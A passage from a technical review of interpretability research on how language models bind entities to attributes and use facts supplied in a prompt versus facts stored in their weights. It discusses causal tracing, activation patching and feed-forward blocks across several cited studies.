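score(i) = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three pointers indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and it is wider when i_P is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights to patched runs of Gemma-2-2B. The formula scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's predictions, where 1 means identical. An exact positional pointer alone scored 0.44, and treating every candidate as equally likely scored 0.50.

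Many of the wrong answers came from groups near the one the positional pointer indicated. Such a mistake would produce "Madrid" in place of "Rome", which is a binding error but not an override. *Mixing Mechanisms* also reports that the lexical pointer weakened as the researchers added filler text between the groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) likewise found, in the same Gemma model, that the positional account worked well at the ends of a list and poorly in the middle.

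A single tag per entity isn't enough when a text gives several facts about each entity. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts stating, for example, that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors at the cities formed a grid, with one direction for the person's position in the text and another for the relation's position. Shifting a vector along the relation direction lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer for the adjacent relation. Shifts in random directions had little effect on accuracy. These experiments changed residual-stream vectors in the middle layers, so they also do not isolate the feed-forward layers' contribution.

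*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) examines how attention uses the tags. In its prompts, box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and the two boxes then swap contents. When asked about box R, the models mostly applied the swap while answering instead of rewriting the boxes' contents when the swap occurred. They redirected a pointer from the rabbit to the sock and fetched "sock" from where it first appeared.

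In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg estimated the difference between two tags and added it to the queries of a small group of heads. The heads then attended more to the other box's item, and that item's score rose. When they made a matching change to the keys, the shift in attention disappeared. This supports Feng and Steinhardt's earlier suggestion that attention heads compare tags, though in Llama models the keys mattered much more than the queries. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds signals for order and for the identity of the queried item in the space where heads match queries to keys.

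With only 38 of its 672 attention heads, Gemma-2-9B reached 89% accuracy on the swap task, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. This shows that the model can do the task without most of its heads. The experiment left the feed-forward blocks running, so it didn't test whether the model needs them.

### Three possible jobs for the feed-forward block

Feed-forward blocks are missing from many accounts of retrieval partly because researchers exclude them from the start. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites earlier work that describes these blocks as key-value memories, but examines only attention. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) patches the residual stream and individual attention heads. A circuit containing only attention heads may therefore reflect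 which components the researchers examined.

One possible job of feed-forward blocks is to add learned information to the fact's own tokens. A block at "Rome" could add that it is a city in Italy, and a block at "France" could add "Paris" before any attention head moves the information. This would help with the prompt about Alice, which never mentions Paris. There is direct causal evidence that feed-forward blocks add learned information at a subject's tokens when a model recalls facts from its weights. They probably do the same for words in a supplied fact, but none of the binding or retrieval experiments above isolates this effect.

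A block could also combine an entity with its attribute. Suppose that attention has brought the tower to the position of "Rome". Let t be 1 if the vector there represents the tower and 0 if it doesn't, and let r do the same for Rome. A ReLU unit with the key (1, 1) and a bias of −1 has the coefficient

ReLU(t + r − 1)

which is 1 if both are present and 0 if only one is. Attention can bring the two together, but adding their vectors does not by itself produce a separate signal for the pair.

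The model may not need such a signal. If the vector at "Rome" contains information about the tower and the one at "Madrid" doesn't, a later head can use that difference to select which city to copy. Also, with 1,000 landmarks and 1,000 cities, using a separate unit to detect each pair would take a million units, and GPT-2 small has fewer than 37,000 feed-forward units in total. Fewer units could be enough if each helped detect many pairs. Tags for order avoid this problem because they do not depend on the particular landmark or city, and a feed-forward block could still help to write them.

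Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch and found a signature of the binding-ID mechanism even in multilayer perceptrons without attention. This shows that binding does not require attention in every kind of network. But these perceptrons were complete networks that processed the whole sequence, whereas a transformer's feed-forward block receives one position at a time, so the result doesn't show that the feed-forward blocks of a language model do the binding.

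A more direct test would run the model on two prompts that differ only in their pairings. It would copy a feed-forward block's output at "Rome" from one run to the other while holding attention's outputs fixed. If the answer switched to "Madrid", the block's output would have carried information about the pairing.

The model must then turn the copied content into an answer at the last position. When the copied word is already the answer, as "Rome" is, a copying head can raise its score without help. When the head copies "France" and the question asks for a city, the model still has to convert "France" into "Paris", unless a block did so at an earlier token. A feed-forward block could do this conversion, and it could also strengthen or weaken a copied "Rome" relative to a learned "Paris". The retrieval and binding experiments do not test either possibility, because they never change only a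 feed-forward block's output after the copied word arrives.

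## Causal tracing and activation patching

Researchers test what a feed-forward block contributes by changing its output while the model is running and observing the effect on the answer. They usually use activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another and was also used in the binding studies. Causal tracing is a version of this technique that damages part of the prompt and then restores activations one location at a time. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts from their weights. Their prompts did not supply the answer, so the results concern learned answers, such as "Paris", rather than answers given in the prompt, such as "Rome". Later experiments trace supplied facts.

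### Three runs of one prompt

In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researchers record its activations and the probability of "Paris". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise obscures which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Paris" falls. The third run uses the noisy vectors again, but the researchers overwrite an activation at one token and layer with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture of clean and corrupted vectors.

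Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect = P_restored − P_corrupted

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. Restoring the outputs of several neighbouring feed-forward blocks at "Tower" raises it to 0.46. The total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.36, so the restored outputs recover 0.36/0.70, or 51%, of the gap. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report this share instead of the raw difference because the gap varies widely between models.

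The 51% share does not mean that these blocks hold 51% of the fact, because another group of blocks might recover 70% on its own. The shares can total more than 100% if both groups supply some of the same information or if later layers amplify either one.

Researchers can separate the effect of feed-forward layers from that of attention by restoring only the feed-forward output, at least for what the block writes directly. Restoring a residual stream vector doesn't separate the two.

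Many researchers measure the logit difference instead of the probability, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this, partly because probability can hide components that work against the right answer, the kind that researchers studying overrides look for. In the example, a component that lowers the logit of "Paris" can reduce its probability by at most 0.10 from the corrupted level, however much it lowers the logit.

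### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single residual stream vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop. This early effect was a new finding. They also found a strong effect in the last layers at the prompt's last token, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from there.

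To separate the effects of feed-forward and attention blocks, they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time, because restoring a single block's output had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring the best window, around layer 32, raised the probability to 16.5%, about eight points above the corrupted run. Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar, although early attention at the subject was more prominent than in GPT-2 XL.

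In a further experiment, the researchers restored a clean vector at the subject token but froze the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring one in higher layers still worked. Freezing the attention outputs did not have this result. Information in the low layers therefore seems to reach the answer through the middle feed-forward blocks.

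Some cases differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". When asked where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on "Madame". Its answer was correct, but looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of her biography.

### How the attribute leaves the subject

If feed-forward blocks recall facts at "Tower", the model still has to pick out the city from its other information about the tower and move it to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each model. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

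Stopping the last position from attending to the subject over several neighbouring layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, such as "is owned by", cut the probability by 35 to 45%, but in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the kind of attribute needed before it receives information from the subject.

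They then used the logit lens on the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To measure this enrichment, they calculated the share of the top 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of early feed-forward blocks to zero at that token reduced the share by about 88% on average, compared with less than 30% for attention.

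Attention usually completes the recall. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top word of at least one attention block's output at the last position matched the model's prediction. The figure for feed-forward blocks was 31.3%. When attention produced the answer in this way, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention had done more than pass on the vector's top word. In 30.2% of such cases, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, compared with 39.3% for GPT-J.

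Attention heads therefore hold some learned facts too, so a head that writes "Paris" at the answer position is not necessarily copying it. Similarly, when the model gives a stored answer instead of a supplied one, a feed-forward block is not necessarily responsible. Still, the 31.3% is large enough that feed-forward blocks at the last position remain a possible source of the answer.

### Newer models

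Both studies used GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the traces on 17 models, using 100 facts for the main comparisons. GPT and LLaMA models mostly followed the earlier pattern. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers had a large effect at the subject's last token. Choe and colleagues conclude that this attention contributes more to recall there than feed-forward blocks do.

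Their own tests gave conflicting results on this point, however. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they restored clean vectors but held either the feed-forward block or the attention block at its corrupted output in the layer where the effect was most concentrated. This reduced the indirect effect by 84% for the feed-forward block and by only 8% for attention. But setting early attention outputs to zero sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's top predictions. The researchers trust the second test more because information can bypass a single frozen attention layer.

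Removing early attention would damage recall even if the feed-forward weights stored every fact, because a feed-forward block at "Tower" can't recognise the Eiffel Tower until attention has brought it the word "Eiffel". Zeroing attention therefore can't show whether an attention block stores the fact or assembles the name.

Park and Jo found a result closer to the original in a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B. Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the early site, with a smaller contribution from early attention. Park and Jo also traced two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Every token in these models can attend to the tokens before and after it.

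In a left-to-right model, the subject's last token is the first position where the whole name is available. This isn't true of diffusion models, yet Park and Jo found the same two sites in them, with feed-forward blocks again most important at the early site. The results for LLaDA are better evidence than those for Dream, because LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from Qwen's weights.

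The early effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. For facts that the paired models predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57% as high as LLaMA-3-8B's, and Dream's was 41 to 72% as high as Qwen's. The early site therefore appears in models other than GPT-2, but how strongly recall is concentrated there varies considerably between models.

### Carrying the answer or guiding later layers

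A restored activation can raise the probability of "Paris" either because it contains information about Paris that later layers turn into the answer, or because it directs later layers to information held elsewhere. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, call these roles content and routing, and try to separate them.

They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and compared the vector at the end of the question with the one for a country on another continent, such as China. They took the difference between the two vectors and removed both the part that distinguished the continents and a direction associated with choosing between records supplied in a prompt. The remaining direction indicated which country the question was about.

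On new wordings, this direction identified the right country of the pair at all 36 layers. Deleting or reversing it damaged the answer more than random changes of the same size did, but only in layers 28 to 36. A probe on an early layer may therefore find information that has no measurable effect on the answer from that layer.

At layer 32, the researchers moved each vector to the midpoint between the two countries along this direction. The model still preferred the right continent in all 96 test questions, though by a smaller margin. Moving the vector to the other country's side changed the preference in 15 questions. Replacing the whole vector with the other question's vector changed it in all 96, but this transfers content and routing together. Ordinary patching of the residual stream also replaces the whole vector, so even when it changes the preference in every question, we can infer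 little about what the copied vector was doing.

Reversing the direction at layer 32 also shifted a measure of continent content at layer 36 towards the wrong continent, which is evidence that the direction can influence later computation. The effect of deleting the direction on that measure was too uncertain to show that the model depends on it. In a related task with two countries in each prompt, Gemma showed a partly similar pattern, while Llama had no sustained range of layers where routing affected the answer. The distinction helps in interpreting a trace, but the order of events in Qwen may not hold for other models.

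The same ambiguity applies to supplied facts. A feed-forward block that strengthens "Rome" and one that writes a binding tag for it would both produce an indirect effect, but only the second would contribute to binding.

### Noise and windows of layers

Large random noise can produce vectors unlike those the model processed in training, and its components may then behave abnormally. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with a gentler corruption that replaces the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower. Across 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak for feed-forward blocks was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced subjects. The clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared when the subject was replaced.

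Zhang and Nanda also saw signs of abnormal behaviour in a task about repeated names. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head that normally attends from a repeated name to its earlier mention largely stopped doing so when noise was added, and this helpful head then appeared harmful in some traces. They call this evidence tentative.

In defence of noise, Meng and colleagues obtained similar traces, with smaller effects, when they matched the noise to the average and spread of real token vectors. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with swapped tokens. The two corruptions also test somewhat different things. Swapping the tower for the Colosseum leaves intact what they have in common, such as being famous landmarks in European capitals, so restoring that information can't have an effect. Swapping is the safer choice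 for studying binding, or which of two similar items goes with which.

Restoring ten layers together makes the location less precise. A peak at layer 17 means that some combination of blocks from about layer 13 to layer 22 matters, and the block at layer 17 may do very little. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers together also gives more pronounced peaks than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone.

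Part of such a difference can come from the probability scale alone. Suppose only "Paris" and one rival are possible, and "Paris" starts at a probability of 0.015. Each of two blocks adds 2 to the logit difference. Restoring either block raises the probability to 0.10, a gain of 0.085. Restoring both raises it to 0.45, a gain of about 0.44, even though the blocks don't interact. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the general reason for preferring the logit scale: most patching effects add up there, while probability exaggerates effects near a threshold.

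Researchers restore windows of layers because recall may build up over many layers, and restoring one layer at a time would then miss it. They can check this by varying the width of the window and reporting single-layer effects as well. Windowed results support the claim that recall involves the early and middle feed-forward blocks much better than they support a claim about any particular layer.

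### Restoring, removing and editing

Restoring an activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to recover the answer, given that the rest of the network still works. Corrupting or removing it in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ when two blocks contribute to the answer. If either block can write "Paris" strongly enough alone, restoring either one recovers the answer, but the model still gives the answer when only one is removed. If both blocks are needed, removing either one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

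Running both tests addresses this problem. Park and Jo set feed-forward outputs to zero in ten-layer windows at the subject's last token and ranked the windows by how much damage this caused. The ranking had a correlation with the one from tracing of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. In these models at least, the blocks that can restore a fact are largely the ones whose removal harms it. However, setting outputs to zero can itself produce unusual vectors, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* generally recommends substituting activations from another prompt instead.

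Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results barely helped predict how well a fact could be edited at a given layer. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, using the editing method of Meng and colleagues. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

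Edits achieved an average score above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. An edit can also override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it, because it only has to add a strong enough new answer at some point in the computation. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate facts. Park and Jo found that tracing predicted the best layers for editing almost perfectly in LLaDA (correlation 0.98) but poorly in Dream (0.33), even though the other methods of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models.

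The edit that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome therefore shows that a feed-forward block at that layer can supply the answer, but it does not confirm that tracing had found where the model stored "Paris". Similarly, if strengthening a block made a model follow its prompt more often, the block might still have played no part in handling supplied facts before the change.

### What a test of binding must show

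*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. Showing binding requires more evidence, because a block could meet all these conditions merely by making "Rome" more likely.

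Prompts that differ only in their pairings can help rule this out, provided the model has no stored answer for the names used. The Colosseum is a poor choice because the weights already link it to Rome. One prompt could state that Ann lives in Rome and Bob in Madrid, and the other that Ann lives in Madrid and Bob in Rome. Researchers would copy the block's outputs at "Rome" and "Madrid" in the second prompt to the same cities in the first, then ask where each person lives. If the outputs carry the pairing, the answer for Ann should change to "Madrid" and the answer for Bob to "Rome". If the patch just promotes "Madrid", both answers will move towards "Madrid".

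"Rome" is the first city in one of these prompts and the second in the other, so the block's output might carry only the order of the cities. A third prompt, "Bob lives in Rome. Ann lives in Madrid", keeps the cities in place and swaps the people. If copying from this prompt also switches the answers, the block's output carries information about the person and not just the order. If it doesn't, the block may still help write the order tags that models use for binding.

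To test whether the model needs the block for binding, researchers could replace the block's output at each city with its average over the two pairings. If the model does need the block, it should then choose between "Rome" and "Madrid" roughly at random. If it starts answering "London", the replacement has damaged more than the pairing. As controls, patches from a reworded prompt with the same pairing and random changes of the same size should not change the answers. The result should also hold for names and cities that were not used to choose the block.

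A block could pass every one of these tests by passing on a link that an earlier layer formed. Researchers could check for this by adapting the freezing experiment of Meng and colleagues. They would copy the whole residual stream at the two cities, just below the block, from the second prompt into the first, while holding the block's outputs at their original values. If the answers still switch, a usable link already existed below the block and influenced the answers without passing through it.

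## Causal tests on facts supplied in the prompt

Traces of GPT-2 XL and later models show feed-forward blocks recalling "Paris" when the prompt doesn't say where the Eiffel Tower is. If the prompt says Rome, the same blocks might recall "Paris" less strongly, carry "Rome" towards the answer, or keep recalling "Paris" in competition with the prompt. Only carrying "Rome" would count as taking up the supplied fact. Several experiments since 2023 have changed or removed supplied facts to find the components that respond, but most can't distinguish between these possibilities.

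### Fakepedia

*A Glitch in the Matrix?* introduced Fakepedia, a set of texts that contradict facts a model has learned. One might describe the Eiffel Tower as a landmark in Rome, and the model is then asked where the tower is. "Rome" would be a grounded answer and "Paris" an ungrounded one. In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, GPT-4-turbo gave ungrounded answers far more often than grounded ones, while Mistral-7B gave grounded answers most reliably of the models tested.

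To study what happens inside a model as it answers, the researchers used Masked Grouped Causal Tracing, their variant of causal tracing. The method starts with the usual clean and corrupted runs. In the third run, it restores one token's activations in all layers at once, whereas Meng and colleagues restored a single layer or a window of ten. Repeating this for different groups of activations produces a set of indirect effects for each answer, which a classifier can use to predict whether the answer was grounded.

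A single feed-forward block usually has too small an effect to measure, so it helps to restore a whole column of activations. But restoring the whole column doesn't show which layers matter. In GPT-2 XL, a column of feed-forward outputs at one token comes from 48 blocks. A strong effect at the last position could come from the middle layers or the final ones, and the difference matters for the claim that late blocks restore the learned answer.

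Grounded and ungrounded answers had distinct patterns of effects. According to the 2023 abstract, the classifier told them apart with 92.8% accuracy for GPT-2 XL, especially because the effects of a few feed-forward blocks predicted ungrounded answers.

The published version of *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, from August 2024, still reports 92.8% for GPT-2 XL, but its abstract omits both this figure and the statement about a few blocks. The abstract says only that the model's computation is enough to distinguish the two kinds of answer. The researchers also traced Llama-2-7B, but the 92.8% does not apply to that model.

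The result supports the view that feed-forward recall is more active when a model overrides its prompt, but the reason is unclear. The feed-forward blocks may fail to take up "Rome", leaving recall of "Paris" to decide the answer. Or the model may represent "Rome" correctly, but the recalled "Paris" may be stronger. The classifier could detect the strong recall equally well in either case.

The two groups of answers may also involve different facts. A model is more likely to override a text about a fact it has learned very well, and such facts may produce large feed-forward effects regardless of the prompt. A study could check this by comparing grounded and ungrounded answers about the same fact, using reworded texts that sometimes change the model's answer.

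### Less recall when a passage gives the answer

In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) on the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The questions were based on 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a passage of five segments of about 20 words each, only one of which contained the answer. For the prompt "Eavan Boland was born in", the passage said that the poet was born in Dublin.

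Wadhwa and colleagues traced the feed-forward blocks on 50 of these prompts. In LLaMA-2, restoring the feed-forward output at the last token of the subject ("Boland" in the question) had an average indirect effect of 0.2 without a passage and 0.0375, about a fifth as much, with one. They conclude that the model hardly uses the knowledge in its feed-forward blocks when a passage is available.

A follow-up, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), reported larger drops at the same position. On more than 1,200 prompts, the effect fell about tenfold in LLaMA-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2. These figures do not separate feed-forward blocks from the rest of the model, so they do not directly replicate the fivefold drop.

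Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject when the prompt had no passage, but they corrupted the entire passage as well when it had one, so the comparison also varied the amount of corrupted text. With a passage, restoring the output at "Boland" leaves roughly a hundred noisy words in the prompt, and the last position still attends to them. The restored output could therefore have less influence on the answer even if the block had recalled "Dublin" just as strongly in the clean run.

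The passage prompts also told the model to use "the context information and not prior knowledge", and this instruction could have caused part of the drop. Part of the drop might also have occurred with an irrelevant passage, since Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Three Regimes*, found that even an unrelated passage can stop a model from giving its learned answer. Tracing the same questions with an irrelevant passage and the same instruction would help separate these explanations.

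Wadhwa and colleagues also measured a token's contribution to the last position through attention, using the length of the vector that the heads carry. They averaged only the largest 5% of these contributions, because most layers contributed almost nothing. Adding a passage reduced the subject's contribution from 9.0 to 5.6 in LLaMA-2 and from 72.6 to 10.7 in Phi-2. The answer word in the passage contributed 7.1 in LLaMA-2 and 20.9 in Phi-2. The subject still contributed almost 80% as much as the answer word in LLaMA-2, which doesn't fit well with the paper's statement that the last position "ignores" the subject.

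Blocking attention gave stronger evidence. With a passage in the prompt, blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the question lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5% in both LLaMA-2 and Phi-2. Blocking attention to the answer word in the passage lowered it by up to 20% in LLaMA-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Without a passage, blocking attention to the subject lowered it by about 95% in LLaMA-2 and nearly 60% in Phi-2.

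Ghosh and colleagues give drops of 20% and 25% for blocking the subject *without* a passage, which conflicts with the earlier paper. In both papers, blocking the subject does less harm when a passage is present, but the sizes of the drops are uncertain.

Blocking the answer word lowered the answer's probability by only a fifth or a quarter. The model may get "Dublin" from later words in the passage whose representations already contain information from it, or recall may make up for the lost copy. If recall is a backup, it could have a small measured effect while the passage is intact and still matter a lot when copying fails.

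The passages agreed with what the models had learned, so a correct answer could come from either source, and the models didn't have to override a learned fact. Subject to the reservations above, the drop in the feed-forward effect is evidence of less recall at the subject, but it doesn't show that a feed-forward block took up "Dublin" from the passage.

### Changing the answer in Atlas's passage

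*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) came closer to testing uptake by changing the answer in the passage. The experiments used Atlas, a question-answering model trained together with a search component. Unlike GPT and LLaMA models, Atlas has a separate encoder, which reads the question and the passage. Its decoder writes the answer while attending to the encoder's output.

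The researchers kept about 1,250 questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage, so it had learned the answers. They wrote each passage from a template such as "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm". They then replaced the answer with another of the same kind, for example "Milan", and measured

Y = log [P(Milan) / P(Stockholm)]

Y is negative when the model gives "Stockholm" a higher probability than "Milan", and positive when "Milan" is more probable. The total effect is the increase in Y when the passage changes from Stockholm to Milan. The indirect effect is the increase in Y when the model is run on the Stockholm passage with some of its activations replaced by those from the Milan run.

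Suppose the model gives "Milan" a probability of 0.01 and "Stockholm" 0.84 with the original passage, and 0.95 and 0.02 with the changed one. Y rises from −4.4 to 3.9, a total effect of 8.3. If copying the feed-forward outputs at the city raises Y to −0.3, the indirect effect is 4.1, about half the total. Because both runs use ordinary passages, this experiment avoids the abnormal vectors that random noise can produce.

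Atlas usually followed the changed passage. When the researchers copied the outputs of six consecutive layers at a time, the largest effects came from the tokens of the replaced answer. Feed-forward outputs at those tokens had larger effects than attention outputs, especially in the middle layers. The paper plots these effects but doesn't state their sizes.

Farahani and Johansson also replaced the full activation at a token while holding the feed-forward outputs at their values from the other passage. This greatly weakened the effect of the replaced answer in the middle layers. Holding the attention outputs fixed weakened it less. They found a similar pattern with real documents from Atlas's own search component.

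This is good evidence that feed-forward blocks in Atlas help carry a supplied answer. "Milan" was only in the prompt, and copying feed-forward outputs from the run that contained it moved the model towards answering "Milan". The freezing experiment is a little harder to interpret because the frozen outputs came from a run with the other city. Freezing may have continued to promote that city as well as removing a useful transformation.

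Farahani and Johansson suggest that the feed-forward blocks convert the answer from the encoder's format into one the decoder can use. Their experiments do not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the result may not extend to GPT and LLaMA models, whose layers all write to one residual stream, so they need no conversion between two networks. Those models might still use feed-forward blocks to process a supplied answer, but for a different reason.

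### How Atlas decides whether to copy

A second set of experiments tested what makes Atlas copy from a passage. All the passages contained a false answer. The researchers added noise to the subject in the passage, such as "Sweden", or to the words expressing the relation, such as "the capital of", and then restored activations. Both kinds of words affected whether Atlas copied, by similar amounts.

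In the early layers, feed-forward and attention outputs at the subject and relation tokens had the clearest effects. The answer tokens became more important in later layers. Farahani and Johansson interpret this to mean that the model first evaluates whether the passage is relevant and then extracts the answer, with both feed-forward and attention blocks involved.

The examples show that this evaluation can be rather crude. The table pairs each passage with the question "What is the capital of Sweden?"

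| What the passage states | Atlas's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden made Milan its official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan is a capital, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Swedes have known Milan well since that year | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan is well known, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Italy, not Sweden, made Milan its official capital | Stockholm | 0.64 |

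When the passage calls Milan the capital of Italy, Atlas returns to "Stockholm", so it doesn't copy every city it reads. But it also answers "Milan" when the passage says only that Milan became well known in Sweden. In this case, the right country's name next to a city seems to be enough for Atlas to copy the city. A few examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that Atlas can copy an answer from the prompt that the prompt doesn't support.

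Restoring the subject could increase copying because the passage and the question then mention the same country. The increase does not necessarily show that a feed-forward block has represented Milan as Sweden's capital.

### Finding components with Jensen-Shannon divergence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, looked for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that depend most on a supplied passage. They tested Qwen2 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), which are newer than the models in most of these studies. The questions came from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. MuSiQue had about 94 sentences of text per question on average.

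The method compares probability distributions over the next word. For distributions P and Q, let M be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_w P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ_w Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

The sums run over the words w in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no word has a nonzero probability in both. For example, if P gives "Rome" 90% and "Paris" 10%, while Q gives "Rome" 20% and "Paris" 80%, the divergence is about 0.40.

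Li, Chen and colleagues generate an answer from the full passage, then remove one sentence at a time and calculate how much the probability distribution for each token of that answer changes. The answer depends most on the sentence whose removal causes the largest total change. This method improved identification of the relevant sentence by about 10.7% on average compared with existing methods.

Next they remove only this top sentence and apply the logit lens to the output of each head and each feed-forward block. A component gets a high score if removing the sentence greatly changes the words that component promotes. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the upper layers, and the highest-scoring feed-forward blocks were in the middle and upper layers.

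The score measures how much a component's output depends on the sentence, which is broader than uptake. A block that writes "Paris" strongly when the prompt doesn't mention Rome, and very little when it does, would score highly because its distribution changes greatly, even though it never writes "Rome". A block that writes *more* "Paris" in response to the sentence would also score highly. The sentence may also affect the block only indirectly, through an attention head in an earlier layer.

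The researchers therefore added another measure, which they call semantic gain. They use the logit lens to find the top word before and after a block, and compare each with the word in the model's response:

gain = cos(e_after, e_response) − cos(e_before, e_response)

Each e is the word's vector in the unembedding matrix, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If a block changes the top word from "Paris" to "Rome" and the model answers "Rome", the gain is positive. Blocks with high divergence often had high gain too, which makes it more likely that they contribute to the response. But the comparison uses the model's response rather than the supplied fact, so in an override, a block that moves "Paris" to the top also has a positive gain.

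It can be hard to tell whether an answer comes from the prompt or from stored knowledge. For example, Qwen2-1.5B was given a passage saying that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings" and answered that a mosquito has two wings. In layers 26 and 27, the probability of "two" rose noticeably after the feed-forward block. The block may have converted the supplied "pair" into "two", or it may have added the number from stored knowledge about mosquitoes. Li, Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation. Changing the passage to "two pairs of wings" would help decide between them, because the supplied answer would then be four.

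In Qwen2-1.5B, removing components with higher divergence scores caused larger drops in the method's accuracy at finding the relevant sentence. This supports ranking components by divergence score, although the test measured the accuracy of attribution rather than the accuracy of the model's answers.

A further test on 200 HotpotQA questions did measure answers. The researchers weakened the top five heads and feed-forward blocks in Qwen2-7B by multiplying their outputs by

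mask = 0.7 + 0.3 × sigmoid(gain)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The rate of answers that contradicted the correct one, even though the passage contained it, fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening five random components gave 12.7%. A separate measure of factual accuracy hardly changed with the selected components, going from 76.1 to 75.9, but fell to 69.4 with random ones.

On 200 questions, the improvement is about ten more correct answers. The experiment changed attention heads and feed-forward blocks together, so either might account for the whole improvement.

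The formula also makes the intervention less selective than it sounds. A gain of zero gives a mask of 0.85. The gain is a difference between two cosines, so it can't be below −2 and the mask can't fall below about 0.74, although Li, Chen and colleagues say the mask is close to 0.7 when the gain is negative. The gain is averaged over many tokens, so it is probably small, which would keep the mask near 0.85. Unless the researchers rescaled the gain first, they mostly reduced all the selected outputs by about 15%.

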